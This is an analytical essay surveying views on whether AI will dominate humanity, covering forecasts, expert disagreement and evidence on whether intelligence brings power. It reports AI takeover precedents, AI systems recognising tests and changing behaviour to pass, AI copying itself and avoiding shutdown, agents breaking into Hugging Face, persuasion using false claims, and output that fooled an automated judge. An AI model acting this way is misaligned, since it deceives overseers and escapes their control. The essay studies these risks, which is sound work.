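The proposal gives up most of what people usually mean by control. A baby can get its mother's attention, but it does not choose where the family lives, and she will overrule it for its own good. According to one of Hinton's slides in Toronto, the machines should want people "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential". Unlike children, who grow up and take over from their parents, people would remain babies indefinitely. By Christiano's definition this is domination, unless the machines would hand back control whenever people asked for it.

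Hinton's hope therefore belongs with the views in which machines dominate without leaving people worse off. His fears also place him with the pessimists, since he puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10% to 20%. He has called for a ban on developing superintelligence, even though he considers more powerful AI inevitable.

Maggie Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, objects that the science behind maternal instinct is doubtful. Many mothers feel no immediate bond with a new baby, and research suggests that they often learn attachment over time. This weakens Hinton's metaphor more than his proposal, because if mothers can learn to care, perhaps machines can too. But it also means that engineers have no simple natural mechanism to copy.

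IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast' Unless Robots Are Taught* (2026) points out that nobody has a reliable way to make a machine care. In effect, Hinton is asking developers to solve the alignment problem by making machines care about people. The difficulties that worry Soares and Christiano would all remain, including how to tell real care from a good imitation. Hinton himself warns that an AI system that recognises a test may change its behaviour to pass. He calls this the "Volkswagen effect", after the carmaker that cheated in emissions tests.

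A further problem with using a mother as the model is that mothers usually put their own children first, sometimes at other people's expense. A machine with a mother's feelings towards the citizens of one country might be terrifying to everyone else. Hinton's proposal requires machines that care for all of humanity, whose members want incompatible things. A mother's care for one baby offers little guidance on how to do that.

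Others think the comparison with a mother is unnecessary. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who spoke on a panel with Hinton in August 2026, described AI as a powerful tool that people can use well or badly, and complained of "fear-mongering". The political scientist Majid Rafizadeh, writing in Arab News, suggests that kindness might come with very high intelligence, without anyone building it in. He says the most intelligent people he meets are often among the kindest, but he also says he isn't using the usual definition of intelligence. He associates high intelligence with seeing other people's points of view and disliking needless suffering. A machine could be superhuman at engineering and strategy without having either trait.

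### Merging with machines

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines. In his books *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that AI will match human intelligence by 2029. He expects that in the 2030s, tiny devices in the brain's blood vessels will connect its outer layer, the neocortex, to remote computers, and that by 2045 this will have made people about a million times more intelligent. He sees this as continuing an earlier change, in which human ancestors gained language and art after their neocortex grew larger.

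If computers attached to someone's brain increase her thinking a millionfold, the brain does only about a millionth of it. Kurzweil accepts that the non-biological part will eventually do most of the thinking. He does not regard this as a loss, because he thinks a person is a pattern that continues while its material changes, as it does when the body replaces its cells. But replacing cells leaves a person's character and way of making decisions roughly as they were, while adding a million times as much thinking might change them.

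In chess, humans eventually contributed nothing to human-computer teams. The same could happen to a person whose brain is connected to a computer, and it might be harder to notice because the computer's conclusions would feel like her own. If the computer had the wrong aims, she could not easily check its work independently.

Timing is also a problem, because companies can release new AI models every few months, while a brain implant has to go through years of trials. Existing implants can help paralysed people move a cursor or produce speech, but this is very far from the merger Kurzweil predicts. He expects AI to speed up the medical research. If it does, people will have to trust very capable machines before they can merge with them, and the merger will come too late to solve the original problem.

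Some people would refuse to merge with machines and others could not afford to, and both groups might be ruled by beings who still called themselves human. Those who did merge would depend on whoever ran the computers that did most of their thinking, so LeCun's worry about centralised control would apply to their own thoughts.

Kurzweil's place in the two-question scheme depends on whether the merged beings count as people. If they do, he predicts that people will stay in charge. Otherwise, he predicts and welcomes machine rule, a position close to Moravec's.

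### Machines as heirs

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec also imagined a kind of merger in which a robot surgeon replaces a conscious patient's brain with a computer simulation, one thin layer at a time. The patient can press a button to switch between the simulation and the original tissue, and consents to each step after finding no difference. Moravec saw this as one way for an individual to join the machines, but he expected the machines to prevail whether or not many people chose it.

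Hans Moravec argued that people inherit much of what makes them human through culture, and that a machine can inherit culture as well as a child can. Machines built from human knowledge would therefore be humanity's children in the sense that mattered most to him. They would work for people for a while, then leave to seek their own fortunes, while people faded away like elderly parents. In *Robot* (1999), he suggested taxing fully automated companies to pay everyone a pension, and gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth. He imagined something closer to a long, comfortable retirement than to a massacre. Kulveit and colleagues would ask why machines or governments should keep paying pensions to people they no longer needed.

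Sutton shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he gave four reasons to expect that AI, or people enhanced by it, will succeed humanity. He said that no authority speaks for humanity as a whole, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. The last reason is close to Warwick's premise, and people who doubt that intelligence brings power will reject it.

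Even if all four reasons are sound, they show only that succession will happen, not that it would be good. Death is also inevitable, but most people favour using medicine to delay it. Sutton welcomes succession because he sees it as a great transition in the history of the universe, from living things that copy themselves without understanding how they work to minds that other minds have designed. He thinks people can choose whether to regard these minds as their offspring and be proud of them. Like parents, people could try to teach them good values without controlling the rest of their lives.

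The view that machine supremacy could be acceptable has some merit. Few people regret that modern humans replaced earlier human species. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that humanity's distant descendants will have strange values whether they are biological or artificial, and that fearing only the artificial ones is a bias. People a thousand years from now might find today's way of life repellent, but few would say this gives anyone today the right to prevent them from existing.

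But children do not normally take anything from their parents by outliving them. Being cleverer would not excuse a son who seized his parents' house and left them to starve. Machines would end up in possession of the Earth both in Moravec's scenario, where humans retire, and in MIRI's, where humans go extinct, but a good argument for the first would not justify the second.

The heirs might also have no inner life. Bostrom has imagined a future full of technological marvels and economic activity, with no conscious beings left to enjoy them. Hinton believes some AI systems may already have subjective experiences. Scientists disagree about this, as IBTimes UK notes, and a system's ability to notice when it is being tested does not show that it feels anything. Even a conscious machine would have inherited very little of what Moravec hoped to pass on if it cared only about copying itself.

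Defenders of succession sometimes say that preferring humans to more intelligent beings is mere prejudice. Hinton questions whether intelligence should decide who has more rights. In Tenerife he said that people think themselves cleverer than chickens and therefore give chickens no rights, then paused to let the audience think about it. If greater intelligence gave machines a right to replace people, it would also give cleverer people a right to replace others, which hardly anyone accepts. One can believe that machines deserve rights, as *Against Coercion* proposes, without believing that they have a right to replace people.

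Moravec and Sutton expect machines to prevail and do not regret it. The main objection for many critics is the one Carlsmith raised, that most people have not chosen this future. Sutton agreed in the interview that such a change should be voluntary, but by his first premise, no authority exists that could consent on humanity's behalf.

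## Where optimists and pessimists part, and what they forecast

Two people may disagree about AI because one has a fact wrong, because they expect different things to happen, or because they want different things. Better data could settle the first kind of disagreement but would do little to settle the last. Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong wanted to know which kind divides optimists from pessimists. For the September 2026 version of *Why They Disagree*, they examined what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast had said about the risks of AI. The podcast's interviews often last two or three hours, and its guests include many AI researchers and company founders.

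### What podcast guests disagree about

Koçak and colleagues used language models to analyse nearly 500 episodes released between 2018 and 2026. The models summarised what each guest said about AI, then picked out every conclusion and the premises behind it. DeepSeek and Claude did each step separately, and GPT-4.1 compared their answers and made the final choice. The models sorted the premises into five kinds: facts about the present or past, forecasts, claims that one thing leads to another, value judgements, and definitions. They also filled in premises that an argument needed but the guest had left unsaid, and about three quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one of these unstated premises.

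The guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk: 87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The models compared each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one, unless the same person had argued for both, and classified 82% of the 9,182 pairs as ones that a single speaker could not hold at once. For those pairs, the models identified the clashing premises. They counted a clash as a "root" if it did not depend on any other, so that settling a different point would not remove it.

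| Kind of premise | Average share of the premises | Average share of the root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional (the remainder) | 5.5% | 4.1% |

Causal claims and forecasts together made up two thirds of the guests' root disagreements. Factual claims made up less than a fifth, though they were well over a third of what the guests said. Twelve speakers made the most common pessimistic argument, that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that had no place for humans. Ten made the most common optimistic one, that nobody has a credible way to build a superintelligence soon.

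Values account for a small share of the disagreements partly because hardly anyone on either side wants humanity to die out. Moravec and Christiano disagree deeply about whether machine rule would be a loss, but a comparison of arguments about extinction would show little of that disagreement. When Koçak and colleagues applied the same method to arguments about AI companions, values accounted for about a third of the disagreements. The method can therefore detect a conflict of values, although the companion sample was small.

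### LeCun and Yampolskiy

Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy disagree about whether superintelligence can be made safe. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that a guarantee of safety would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a hundred years or more, while modifying itself and interacting with people who have bad intentions. LeCun expects gradual progress, in which developers add guardrails to a machine as clever as a cat before anyone builds a cleverer one. He points out that engineers had no general theory of safety for the turbojet, but made it safe by refining its design over decades.

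Koçak and colleagues report seven disagreements between the two men, three of which the models classed as roots. The first is a forecasting disagreement over whether capability will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up. Four of the others depend on it, including whether AI is more like a turbojet or a perpetual motion machine. The second is a causal disagreement over whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones before the damage became irreversible. The third is whether people will find countermeasures to AI, as they have to earlier technologies, even though a fatal failure would leave no second chance.

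The models labelled the third root factual, but no historical record could settle a dispute about whether history is a guide to this case. The third root also overlaps heavily with the second, since both depend on whether people could recover from a failure. Another reader might have counted two roots, neither of them factual, so the percentages in the table are not accurate to the decimal places shown.

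The two conclusions are also less opposed than they look. LeCun concludes that the risks are manageable, and Yampolskiy that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. A risk can be manageable without such a guarantee. People accept the risk of flying, for example, although nobody can guarantee that an airliner will never crash. LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about whether people would survive the first serious failure and be able to learn from it.

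Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. They compared the arguments with summaries the models had written, and did not check the later step in which the models decided which disagreements were roots. The material also comes from a single podcast, whose host chooses the guests and the questions. Guests may give the reasons that sound best in an interview rather than the ones that convinced them. A study in which people questioned one another directly for two months is therefore a useful comparison.

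### Two months of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an "adversarial collaboration", a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute organised it in April and May 2023. Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics, including nine "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events a year or two ahead. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and similar experts who were concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended some of these experts.

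The participants read background material, argued on an online forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each tried to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion.

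The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. At the end, the most worried sceptic gave 2% and the least worried member of the concerned group gave 2.4%, so the two groups still did not overlap. Little of the small convergence was due to the discussion. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another had moved some probability from catastrophe to a takeover that people might survive, in which AI would still be in charge.

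The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the medians do not show what experts in general believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments is not the main cause of the disagreement.

### What would have changed their minds

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's position. They and the organisers suggested about 250, mostly about whether something would happen by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

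An example from Rosenberg and colleagues helps explain why the effect is so small. A sceptic puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and sees a 20% chance of some alarming discovery by 2030. If the discovery happens, the sceptic's estimate rises to about 3.4%, and if it does not, the estimate falls to about 0.4%. This would count as a fairly informative question, but even the alarming discovery would leave the sceptic's estimate far below 20%.

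The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment research. The sceptics cared most about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways, because they did not trust long theoretical arguments. Neither group expected to learn much about the danger from AI's effect on the economy over the next few years or from its progress on many common tests. Participants did expect to learn a lot from whether others in their own group changed their minds. Relying on each other in this way is sensible if those people notice new evidence first, but it could also keep a whole group wrong for a long time.

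Much of the disagreement was about when things would happen and how bad they would be.

| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes extinction or lasting collapse by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Chance of extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being because of AI, within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
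| Year by which AI has displaced humans as the main force deciding what happens | 2450 | 2045 |

The concerned group's estimate is more than 150 times the sceptics' in the first row but only a third higher in the third. The last row is the most relevant to machine domination. Participants gave the year in which AI would, whether for good or ill, have at least as much power relative to people as people had relative to other species in 2023. The median sceptic expected this four centuries later than the median concerned participant. Yet both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in almost all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The sceptics therefore expected a very long period in which machines could think better than people but did not yet have that much power over them.

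All this was in 2023, when the newest AI system was a chatbot. The sceptics had said that real demonstrations would move them more than theory. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was much closer to such a demonstration than anything they could have seen at the time. It did not settle the question about METR, which also required an AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but a sceptic who stood by what they said should be somewhat more worried than in 2023.

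### The institute's 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a larger panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked how likely AI was to cause a disaster that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work.

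| Disaster happens by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The experts thought faster progress was more dangerous because it would leave governments and society less time to adapt. Some who doubted that a disaster would get this large expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first, which was also Carlsmith's main hope. The survey closed a month before the attack on Hugging Face, so these answers do not reflect it.

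In a 2022 tournament, the institute asked an earlier group about disasters from AI. The median expert gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.13%. The 2026 figures apply to particular scenarios and come from different people, so they don't show that experts have become less worried.

Someone can expect AI to do more good than harm and still give a 10% chance of mass death. In a survey that the institute ran a few weeks earlier, 57.5% of experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The experts also disagree a lot, which the medians don't show. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts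 and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### Probabilities from individuals and surveys

Several prominent researchers have published estimates much higher than the panel's median. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over one year and 15% over three. In his lectures two months later, he gave a figure of about 50%, but only for the case where companies build AI as fast as they can, so it doesn't show that his overall estimate had tripled. However, Infobae quotes him as calling developments over the previous three to six months extremely alarming.

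Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist at the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the UK government, gives about a 50% chance that "we all die" because of AI smarter than humans (*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans within a decade, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. Hinton gave his figure of 10% to 20% in a BBC radio interview in December 2024.

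The organisation AI Impacts surveys AI researchers about the future of their field. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW that the median respondent sees something like a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all if we keep building it". Scher has a strong view of his own, and his summary may be narrower than what the researchers had in mind, because earlier AI Impacts surveys asked about extinction together with similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

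| Source | Date | Event | Time span | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | 1 year; 3 years | 4%; 15% |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover, if companies go as fast as possible | Open | About 50% |
| Irving | October 2026 | Everyone dies because of AI | Open | About 50% |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | More than 10% |
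| Hinton | December 2024 | AI wipes out humanity | 30 years | 10% to 20% |
| AI Impacts survey, according to Scher | Reported in 2026 | AI kills everyone, if development continues | Open | About 10% (median) |
| Expert panel | May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people, if progress is rapid | By 2100 | 10% (median) |

### Why the figures do not line up

Four of the rows give a figure of about 10%, but for different risks. A disaster that killed one person in five would count toward the expert panel's estimate but not Hubinger's. His estimate covers ten years, while the panel's covers more than seventy and applies only if AI progresses rapidly. So someone who agreed with the panel's median would be far less worried than Hubinger.

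Takeover and extinction can also happen separately. Machines could take over, in Christiano's sense, and leave everyone alive. If half of all takeovers led to extinction, a 15% chance of takeover would mean a 7.5% chance of extinction by that route. People could also go extinct without a takeover, if somebody used AI to design a pathogen that killed everyone. The adversarial collaboration's definition of existential catastrophe excludes a world in which billions of healthy people live under machines they cannot remove. Carlsmith's definition could include such a world, so his estimate of more than 10% by 2070 covers some futures that the collaboration left out.

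Experts give much higher probabilities when the threshold for harm is lower. On the same 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a survey of 272 experts, counted as catastrophic any outcome with more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable but less tangible harm. The experts put the chance of such an outcome within five years above 10% for 18 of the 24 types of risk they considered. A headline that gave the percentage without defining "catastrophe" could make these experts sound more pessimistic than Hubinger.

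Forecasts over different time spans are also easier to compare as annual rates. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, while 15% over three years is more than 5% a year. Christiano's two September figures imply that he expects the annual risk to rise. A steady 4% a year would add up to only 11.5% over three years, so reaching 15% requires about 6% in each of the second and third years.

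### What these probabilities are worth

When a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on many days, we can check whether it rained on about 30% of them. Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked this way, because extinction would happen at most once and leave no one to check them. Most research on forecasting covers events less than two years away, so even excellent forecasters have no proven skill at predicting events as far off as 2100.

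Comparable past cases would help, but people disagree about which cases are comparable. The sceptics in the 2023 study tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which suggests a tiny probability. The concerned participants started from what happened to mammoths and other large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived, which suggests a large one. Neither starting point is obviously wrong, and much of the gap may have existed before anyone considered the facts about AI.

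According to Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, a Russian-language news report, Irving concluded several years ago that the risk was between 10% and 90% and that he could not narrow it down. He later decided that the honest thing was to give the middle of the range. His 50% therefore reflects how little anyone knows rather than a calculation. Christiano also calls his figures subjective.

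Forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions can partly show how far to trust their long-term forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the 2022 forecasts on 38 questions with outcomes by mid-2025, and found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. That result gives no reason to prefer either the experts' estimate of a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 or the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%.

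More recently, the institute's panel forecast the length of the longest software task that an AI system would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs for it. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, so the experts had probably underestimated the pace of progress. This matters for the risk estimates because the panel considered rapid progress about five times as dangerous as slow progress, but it does not show that the estimate for either scenario is wrong.

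A rough probability can still guide decisions. One of the 2023 sceptics argued that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance amounts to 48 million expected deaths, which would justify heavy spending on safety. The same risk might not justify a ban on advanced AI if the ban also delayed cures for common diseases, so the difference between 0.1% and 25% matters more when the proposed measures have greater drawbacks. The people who give these estimates may have interests of their own. Infobae cites Gizmodo's remark that urgency helps some safety organisations raise money, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to treat that as the whole explanation.

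### Three cruxes

Examining the beliefs behind these probabilities makes more sense than averaging them, which would not resolve the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute identified four questions that divided its two groups: how soon AI will far surpass people, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond. The podcast arguments concern many of the same questions.

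How hard it would be to kill everyone is part of the broader question of whether greater intelligence brings greater power. Pinker and Narayanan think laws and the need for factories and human cooperation would limit even a brilliant machine. If they are right, the scenarios MIRI and Christiano describe would not happen, whatever the machines' goals.

The second crux is whether capable machines would seek power over people. LeCun thinks a drive to dominate has to come from evolution or from designers, while others expect power to be useful for almost any goal. A convincing case that machines would not seek power would largely remove the fear that they will seize it, but not the fear of the gradual loss of power that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

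The third crux is whether people could keep control as progress speeds up. It combines the remaining two beliefs, about the speed of progress and the response of society, because a slow response may be good enough if AI takes decades to surpass people, but even a quick one may fail if it takes months. This was also the first root of the disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy. Someone who believes that intelligence brings power and that machines would seek power can still be an optimist if they expect people to notice and correct failures in time.

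None of these cruxes settles whether machine rule would be bad, which depends partly on values.

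## Does greater intelligence bring greater power?

People who think intelligence brings power usually argue from cases in which a cleverer or more skilful side beat a stronger one, most often humans and apes, the Spanish conquests in the Americas, and chess. Since 2025, researchers have also gathered narrower but more reliable evidence by measuring how well AI systems turn ability into results, for instance when they argue with strangers or do paid work.

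### Humans and apes

Human brains have been about their present size for most of the past 300,000 years. For nearly all of that time, people lived in small groups with simple tools. They may have hunted some large animals to extinction, but they could not have cleared a rainforest or run a zoo. Their power over other apes grew enormously, with little change in their brains, because each generation learned from the one before.

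Without that knowledge, an intelligent person can be helpless. The explorers Burke and Wills died in 1861 at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people had lived for thousands of years. The two men had gathered a local staple food but probably did not know how to prepare it properly.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this kind of history that human power comes from tools rather than biology. *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that the tools themselves came from intelligence. Both can be right, since intelligence may have been necessary for human power but taken hundreds of thousands of years to produce it. A machine would not have to wait that long. Training on text gives it much of what people have written down, and a company can copy an improved model to every data centre it owns. But much practical skill, such as a technician's sense that a sample looks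 wrong, is never written down.

### The conquistadors

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, argued against a common objection that an AI could take over the world without starting out more powerful than everyone else combined. His examples were three commanders who made large conquests with small forces. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200 men. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, a tiny and distant country.

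The Spanish conquests in the Americas owed much to disease and local allies. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed the emperor who had just driven the Spanish out. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed an earlier emperor and set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. By Kokotajlo's own figure, 98% of Cortés's army was native.

Kokotajlo replies that disease played no part in Afonso's success. He also says the allies support his argument, because they show that a small force can use other people's strength. This is a good reply to the objection he started with, but it does not connect power with intelligence. The Spanish were no cleverer than the Aztecs. They had steel, horses and ships, they had already conquered islands in the Caribbean, and they met an empire whose neighbours hated it.

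Famous conquests are also a biased sample. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four of them survived. The records are biased too, Gardiner observes in *The Aztec Empire*, because the Spanish wrote many of them to justify what they had done. Kokotajlo warned readers that he was not a historian and was still unsure how the conquistadors had succeeded. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that reading more history had not changed his overall opinion.

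The conquests are most useful as evidence about divided societies. Cortés needed to win over only one large faction, the Tlaxcalans, who had their own reasons for fighting the Aztecs. An AI seeking allies would also find many rivalries among companies and governments.

### Chess without a queen

Chess games at odds, in which the stronger player starts without a piece, can measure how much skill makes up for a lack of resources. Programmers have trained versions of the chess engine Leela for these games, and they try to create positions in which a person is likely to go wrong instead of looking for the best move against a perfect opponent. Without a knight, Leela is very roughly an even match for a strong grandmaster; without a rook, for a strong master; and without a queen, for a strong club player. The human does better with more time to think.

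Elo ratings measure chess players' skill, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts their scores. A player rated *D* points below an opponent should score 1 / (1 + 10<sup>*D*/400</sup>) points per game on average, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. The table applies this formula to an engine rated 3,600, using round numbers.

| Engine starts without | Human rating at which results are even | Rating gap that the piece cancels | Human's expected score in a normal game |
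|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 2,700 | 900 | 1 point in about 180 games |
| Rook | 2,400 | 1,200 | 1 point in about 1,000 games |
| Queen | 2,000 | 1,600 | 1 point in about 10,000 games |

These figures are only illustrative, partly because engines get their ratings mostly by playing other engines. Still, a club player who would almost always lose a normal game to an engine has an even chance with an extra queen. Skill can replace a lot of material, but not all of it, since an engine with only its king left cannot win.

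Chess may exaggerate what skill can achieve outside the game. A chess engine has complete information about the board and the rules, while a general or a chemist has to find out how the world responds. A person facing an AI could also call for help, change the rules or refuse to take part, none of which would help someone win at chess. But chess may also understate the advantage of intelligence, because an engine can't add new pieces or take control of its opponent's. In the real world, an intelligent machine might invent new tools and persuade people to change sides.

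### Persuading people

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether AI is more persuasive than people who are unusually good at changing minds. British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages, usually for about 14 minutes, with an AI system or a person who argued for the policy, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

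| Human persuaders | Points by which they raised agreement | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 of the best performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. No one in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

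The AI won mainly by producing more material. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Among both people and machines, those who made more claims tended to persuade more. False claims seemed to work about as well as true ones, and participants were very bad at telling them apart.

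These results show that the AI had a clear advantage in persuasion, but not that it understood people more deeply. At human speed, it only drew with the champions. But a company can increase the AI's speed by buying more computers, and there is little reason to slow it down in a real dispute. Speed might matter less in a spoken conversation, where nobody can take in 294 words at once.

Changing an opinion on a questionnaire is easier than getting someone to act. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence. The AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

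Most of the effect on opinions faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, Hackenburg and colleagues detected no effect on a new decision about donating.

A small effect could still matter if an AI could reach enough people. Talking to ten million people for 14 minutes each would take about 2.3 million hours, or more than 1,100 years of full-time work for one person. An AI company could run those conversations in parallel. But even if its AI were excellent at persuasion, the company would still have to get ten million people to start and continue the conversations, whereas the researchers paid their participants.

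The power also went to whoever directed the AI. Save the Children received the money because researchers had told the system to raise it. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuasive AI could strengthen rich campaigns and governments, or the AI companies, which can decide what their models argue for.

### Breaking into computers

The UK AI Security Institute tests how well AI models can hack simulated company networks. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had completed all 32 steps of an attack in 3 out of 10 attempts. The model averaged 22 steps, and the next best model averaged 16. The institute estimated that the whole attack would take a human about 20 hours.

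The simulated networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Real companies that are careful about security are harder targets. OpenAI's agents still got into Hugging Face, although the company contained them.

Skill at hacking turns into power quickly because the target is software. An AI agent finds out within seconds whether a step has worked, and other copies of it can use the same method immediately. Keeping that power is harder, because a stolen password stops working once someone changes it, and controlling a company's computers does not make its employees obey. Hacking could still do enormous damage to a hospital or a power station, so an attacker that only wanted to threaten people would need to keep much less control.

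### Doing paid work

An AI that could earn money would have a more ordinary route to power. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested how much freelance work AI agents could do in *Remote Labor Index*. They collected 240 projects that people had completed on the job site Upwork, such as animated advertisements and floor plans. Half the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Three human evaluators compared each AI's work with the freelancer's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good.

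| Date | Best AI system | Projects done to a professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| 10 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Christiano cited this test in his second lecture, although the figure Infobae quotes him as giving for a year earlier was slightly too low. The latest score also comes from one unusually strong model. In the November ranking reported in Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news article, Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8%.

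Human evaluators matter here because AI is still poor at checking this kind of work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an automated judge that passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was a shapeless mess, which a judge could discover only by opening the model.

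The Center for AI Safety also found that AI systems did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. The systems could not do some jobs that a professional finishes quickly, such as transcribing music, but they took only minutes to finish some coding and digital art projects that would have taken a person hours. A rise in the overall score therefore doesn't mean that AI can do every job up to a certain length.

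Finishing 41% of the projects in the index does not show that AI agents could take 41% of the freelance market. The index leaves out physical work and anything that requires talking to the client. The agents also receive a clear brief for a job that somebody else has already won, whereas a freelancer has to find customers, agree a price and get paid. An AI would have to do these things too to earn money of its own.

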